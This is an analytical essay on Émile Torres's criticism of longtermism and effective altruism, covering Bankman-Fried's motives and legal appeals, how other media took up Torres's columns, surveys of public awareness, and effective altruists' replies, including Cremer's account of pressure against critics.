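Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk can also be explained without longtermism, because it comes from maximising expected value, whatever the money is for. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who cares only about expected value should never stop. After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, while the chance that anything still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Most longtermists would be horrified, since their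 main practical advice is to avoid destroying the world. Still, the vast numbers in longtermism may have made big gambles more attractive to him, because a donor who wants to fill a galaxy with people never runs out of uses for money.

Self-interest would also explain much of Bankman-Fried's conduct. The appeals court found that he used FTX as his "own personal piggy bank", according to Neumeister, and spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments. A longtermist might defend the contributions and investments as ways of gaining influence or making more money to give away, but the real estate is harder to defend. Others in the industry committed fraud without being longtermists. Alex Mashinsky, whose crypto lender Celsius went bankrupt four months before FTX, later pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 12-year sentence.

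The courts have not decided which explanation is right, and they did not need to. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. Kaplan also found that he had repeatedly lied on the witness stand, so his own account of his motives is weak evidence.

On appeal, Bankman-Fried complained that the judge had excluded evidence that his investments were sound and would eventually have repaid investors in full. Some did turn out well, and the journalist Molly White notes that FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic substantially helped to repay customers. The appeals court rejected the argument in June 2026, holding that customers were victims of fraud as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it (quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal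 denied by federal court*, 2026). His argument relied on how the investments turned out, while the legal question was only whether he had deceived people. This resembles the dispute between utilitarians and their critics, but it doesn't show that he stole for the sake of the future.

Bankman-Fried lost a request for a new trial in April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026) and applied for a presidential pardon in June. Most recently, in September, he petitioned the Supreme Court to challenge his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

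MacAskill now blames what he calls the corruption of power and success. He told Mounk that introducing Bankman-Fried to effective altruism was "a matter of great shame", and described him as extremely arrogant, overconfident and willing to take risks. In his view, people who win bets that others doubted easily come to think that they are God and that everyone else is slow. MacAskill has an obvious interest in blaming character and power rather than ideas he helped to spread, but his explanation fits the evidence at least as well as Torres's. It leads him to call for oversight and institutional checks, so that nobody has to rely on a powerful person being good. Torres made a similar demand in July when writing about Musk.

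## How other media took up the columns, and how effective altruists answered

In the autumn of 2022, several magazines published attacks on longtermism that resembled Torres's, but the writers may not have taken the argument from Salon. Torres had been making it since at least March 2021, and other critics reached parts of it on their own. From 11 November, the fall of FTX also gave editors a reason to run pieces on Bankman-Fried's philosophy. So we can credit a column with influence only where a later writer used it or an interviewer asked Torres about it.

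### Who used the columns

Reich and Manuali's review in the Winter 2023 issue of Democracy borrows most clearly from the columns. They credit Torres with analysing scores of Forum posts about marketing, and repeat the example that early members chose the name "effective altruism" for its public appeal. They don't name Salon in the text, but the analysis and the example are both in the September column, where Torres gives two of the rejected names, "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network". Reich sat on GiveWell's board from 2013 to 2019, and the review praises GiveWell's work, so Torres's evidence reached at least one reader who liked effective altruism's original programme. The review was prompted by MacAskill's book and mentions Bankman-Fried's fall only in passing.

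Reich and Manuali also made the marketing charge more specific. If MacAskill asks only that future people matter significantly, they argued, nearly everyone already agrees, and concern for people alive now and in the near future justifies the policies he recommends. If he wants more than that, he should say so. They found no philosophical reason for the gap and concluded that branding explained it. Like Torres, they were too quick to rule out an honest reason, since MacAskill had said he was less sure of the stronger claim.

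Podcasters took an interest earlier. Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry, interviewed Torres on Tech Won't Save Us in *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*. The episode notes link to Torres's writing on longtermism and Musk, probably including the April column, and mention Musk's retweet about Bostrom's paper, so Marx must have released the episode after 24 May. A second interview, *Don't Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch*, covered the same ground as the September column. Dave Troy talked to Torres for more than an hour and a half on Dave Troy Presents in *Against Longtermism with Émile Torres* (2022). The episode came out five days after the August column, but Troy's summary echoes the 2021 line about a dangerous secular belief system. Torres opened the September column with a question from an interviewer on another podcast, Griftonomics, who had asked, "So, what's the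 grift?"

Marx later wrote the New Statesman's piece on MacAskill, *Elon Musk's useful philosopher*. It quotes Torres on simulated people and repeats the Reddit answer about digital minds that Torres had used in September. It came out on 14 November, three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, but doesn't mention the company, so it belongs with the coverage of MacAskill's book. Torres had quoted one of Marx's jokes about longtermist fundraising in September, so the two were already following each other's work. The piece is good evidence that Marx drew on Torres, but not that the columns persuaded anyone new.

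Curio, a service that turns articles into audio, released a 27-minute recording of the August column on 31 August, and a translator who had read the column by 4 September put it into Chinese. Wikipedia's article on MacAskill's book includes Salon in its list of reviews, which gave later readers a way to find Torres's criticism.

Torres was clearly a source for *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, an October review in The New Republic, but it is harder to tell whether the Salon columns were. The review quotes Torres without saying where the words first appeared, uses some of Torres's favourite quotations from Beckstead and Greaves, and describes the book's mild longtermism as "a kind of gateway drug". But the reviewer had finished reading the book in June, before four of the five columns came out. The review also avoids Torres's August mistake about Greaves. It attributes to Cowen the idea of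 moving resources from the poor to the rich. Cowen had written that utilitarianism seems to support this if we care deeply about the distant future.

### The older essays, and the coverage of FTX

Vice published its long article in November because of the FTX collapse. It quotes one line by Torres, again without giving the source. It also makes a stronger claim about motives than Torres did, interpreting Bankman-Fried's cynical messages to Piper as a "doubling down of longtermism".

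The article's best evidence comes from a 2017 piece by MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, his co-founder at 80,000 Hours. They said it was wrong to encourage people to become bankers and commit fraud for charity, but that doing harm might be justified in exceptional circumstances, such as when the expected benefits were 100 times larger than the harm. That test is hard to meet for someone buying malaria nets, but easy, at least in theory, for a donor who believes that trillions of future lives are at stake.

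Torres's 2021 essays reached further than the Salon columns. Readers of MetaFilter were already arguing about the Current Affairs essay on 2 August 2021, a year before MacAskill's book came out. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, credited Torres by name in *The Hinge of History* on 8 October 2021. He had presumably read the Current Affairs essay, since the Aeon essay came out eleven days later. Singer repeated Torres's warning that a focus on extinction can make every other problem seem almost insignificant, and recalled that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. He added that he didn't think any living advocate of the idea would countenance atrocities. He advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now. Torres cited Singer's article for support in the September 2022 column.

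In April 2023, Salima Hamirani told listeners to her FoC Media (2023) programme on longtermism that she had discovered the subject through Torres's Aeon essay, which she found while scrolling Twitter. The philosopher Alice Crary cited the same essay that spring in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* and thanked Torres for helpful correspondence, but she cited none of the Salon columns.

Crary also had her own argument, and had already criticised effective altruism in the same journal, Radical Philosophy, in 2021. She argues that measuring well-being from a detached, impartial standpoint hides the history behind injustices such as racism. She thinks longtermism would be corrupt even if its donors obeyed every law, and calls Bankman-Fried's suspected fraud a "sideshow". Her article is therefore weak evidence that the November column was influential, since that column uses him as its main example.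 She also praised Kieran Setiya's essay on MacAskill's moral mathematics, which the Boston Review had published five days before Torres's August column.

### What the public noticed

Surveys suggest that most Americans were unaware of the argument. In April 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 6,130 US adults whether they had heard of effective altruism, then checked whether they could explain it. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* estimated that 6.7% of adults had heard of it by a generous standard and 2.6% by a strict one. In the same survey, 11.2% claimed to know of Singer and 2.1% of MacAskill, so an endorsement from Singer probably helped Torres more than one from almost anyone else in the field would have.

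*Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* estimates how many US adults had heard of effective altruism in October 2023, after the book, the columns and the FTX collapse. About 16% would claim to have heard of it, but only 3% passed a basic check and about 1% passed a stricter one. The researchers called this roughly in line with their 2022 results, but cautioned that small changes are hard to detect when so few people know the term.

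By early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 5% of adults claimed to have heard of "longtermism", while 8% claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up. By the strict standard, people who actually knew of effective altruism rated it 4.4 on average if they had also heard of FTX and 5.6 if they had not. FTX may have damaged the movement's reputation, but people who follow financial scandals could also differ in other ways. None of these surveys isolates the effect of Torres's columns, and they provide little information about journalists, donors and students, the readers most likely to have seen the columns.

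Torres continued to criticize effective altruism and longtermism after 2022. Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) introduces Torres as having recently become a prominent critic of both. In a later New Statesman essay, *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity*, Torres again warned, as in the November column, that utopian hopes could end in violence.

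Torres also extended their criticism beyond longtermism, the main subject of the Salon columns. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share origins and let their believers use the threat of extinction to justify costly or harmful projects, especially in artificial intelligence. The broader label makes it easier to explain why people who have never read MacAskill talk as he does about the far future, but harder to say what any one person believes. Others have offered rival explanations of Musk, including Slobodian and Tarnoff in 2026.

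### Whether to answer

Effective altruists wrote most of their long replies in 2021. In March, Belfield answered "The Case Against Longtermism", a critique Torres had written before the two magazine essays. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, written for outsiders, Balwit addressed the essays and complained, among other things, that Torres treated philosophy papers as advice for everyday life. An employee of the Future of Humanity Institute responded to the Aeon essay in *Remarks about longtermism*, suggesting that a successful attack on one version of the idea might help people find better ones. In *The Phil Torres essay in Aeon attacking Longtermism*, a Forum member argued that Torres's distrust of technological progress, taken at face value, would require economic changes that most people would reject, especially in poor countries.

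Another member questioned whether longtermism forces the choice Torres describes. The member accepted that the best thing for the far future could in theory be terrible for people now, but thought that in practice preventing pandemics or nuclear war is plausibly a good use of charity even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The member added that anyone who did face the terrible choice could stop being a longtermist. This is a reasonable defence of what the movement funds, but a much weaker defence of the theory, because it relies on people abandoning longtermism when following it would require too much of them.

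The August Salon column got much less attention. Atsina, a Forum member new to Torres's work, thought many of its quotations were cherry-picked but asked others for the strongest version of the criticism. Two people commented, but neither offered that stronger version. One linked to Belfield's and Balwit's replies. The other said the worst thing about the article was that it was in Salon, called it seriously uncharitable, and thought it had "negative value" as an explanation of longtermism. Since the column repeated much of what Torres had written in 2021, linking to the old replies was reasonable, but they could not cover its new material on Musk and on MacAskill's book.

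Some members had argued in 2021 against responding to Torres. One warned that answering on Twitter would only draw more attention to the essay, and quoted Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who preferred writing clearer explanations of his own views to answering critics directly. Another pointed out that a Forum post would not reach Aeon's readers or Wikipedia. According to Torres, the Centre for Effective Altruism's guidance on dealing with journalists also included "flagging" critical articles so that leaders could decide whether to respond. Torres took this as a sign of image control, though it is ordinary practice for organisations that deal with the press.

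The member's worry about Aeon's readers was reasonable. Neither Marx nor Reich and Manuali mention Balwit's or Belfield's replies, although both pieces draw on Torres. Not answering may have kept some people from hearing of the columns, but writers who had already found them were left with only Torres's side. Answering also helped at least once, since Torres restored in Salon the qualifier that Balwit had found missing from Bostrom's sentence.

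### Cremer's account and the charge of silencing

In the September column, Torres accuses effective altruists of welcoming the criticism they like and trying to censor the rest. Torres quotes David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, as agreeing that some members had been "intimidated, silenced, or 'canceled'". The fullest evidence comes from Zoe Cremer, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who in 2021 wrote a paper with the political scientist Luke Kemp criticising what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk.

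Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they expected them to be sceptical. She said the two of them lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending the donors the field depends on. She added that she didn't know whether the fear was justified, and thanked the many effective altruists who had argued with the paper on its merits and improved it. Torres quotes her on the losses and the pressure but leaves out both qualifications.

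Even with them restored, her account is serious. She wrote under her own name about events she had witnessed, while she still worked in the field. But Torres's phrase "cancel culture" doesn't describe it very well, because nobody in her account needed to order anyone to keep quiet. If a few donors pay for most of the research, people who depend on them may discourage criticism without being asked, even if the donors would not have minded.

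Several Forum members had said that Torres's earlier version of the charge did not match their experience. One said it might still have happened and should be taken seriously. Another declined to investigate because he no longer trusted Torres, citing the essay's use of Häggström's thought experiment about Germany. Häggström complained in the discussion that Torres had repeatedly cited him in ways that made him look like an opponent of longtermism. His complaint was a reason to check Torres's quotations, but Cremer's later account did not depend on Torres's reliability. Members who had never written anything likely to upset a donor might also never have faced the pressure she described. She said that some people agreed with her in private but asked her not to link their names to her arguments. The dispute between Torres and members of the movement also became personal, and both sides complained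 of harassment.

*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a post by effective altruists, makes a similar complaint. They say that few fundamental critiques get funding, and that they have heard of people whose superiors discouraged them from criticising prominent figures. One of their main examples is again Cremer and Kemp, so the post gives Torres's charge less independent support than it seems to.

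MacAskill replied to Cremer's post while on holiday, saying it pained him to hear what had happened and offering to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Torres doesn't mention this reply, but does cite The New Yorker's report that Cremer was later disappointed that MacAskill had listened to her "perfunctorily and done nothing". Her proposals went beyond funding critics and included protection for whistle-blowers, less reliance on technology billionaires and more say for ordinary members over grants.

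Less than a year later, FTX collapsed, and the FTX Future Fund could no longer pay $160 million it had promised, according to Vice. MacAskill then said publicly that he had been wrong to give such measures a low priority. Cremer, posting on the Forum as CarlaZoeC, said it would be ridiculous to blame MacAskill alone. But Cremer added that he could easily have made sure something was done, because he was better placed than most to delegate the work.
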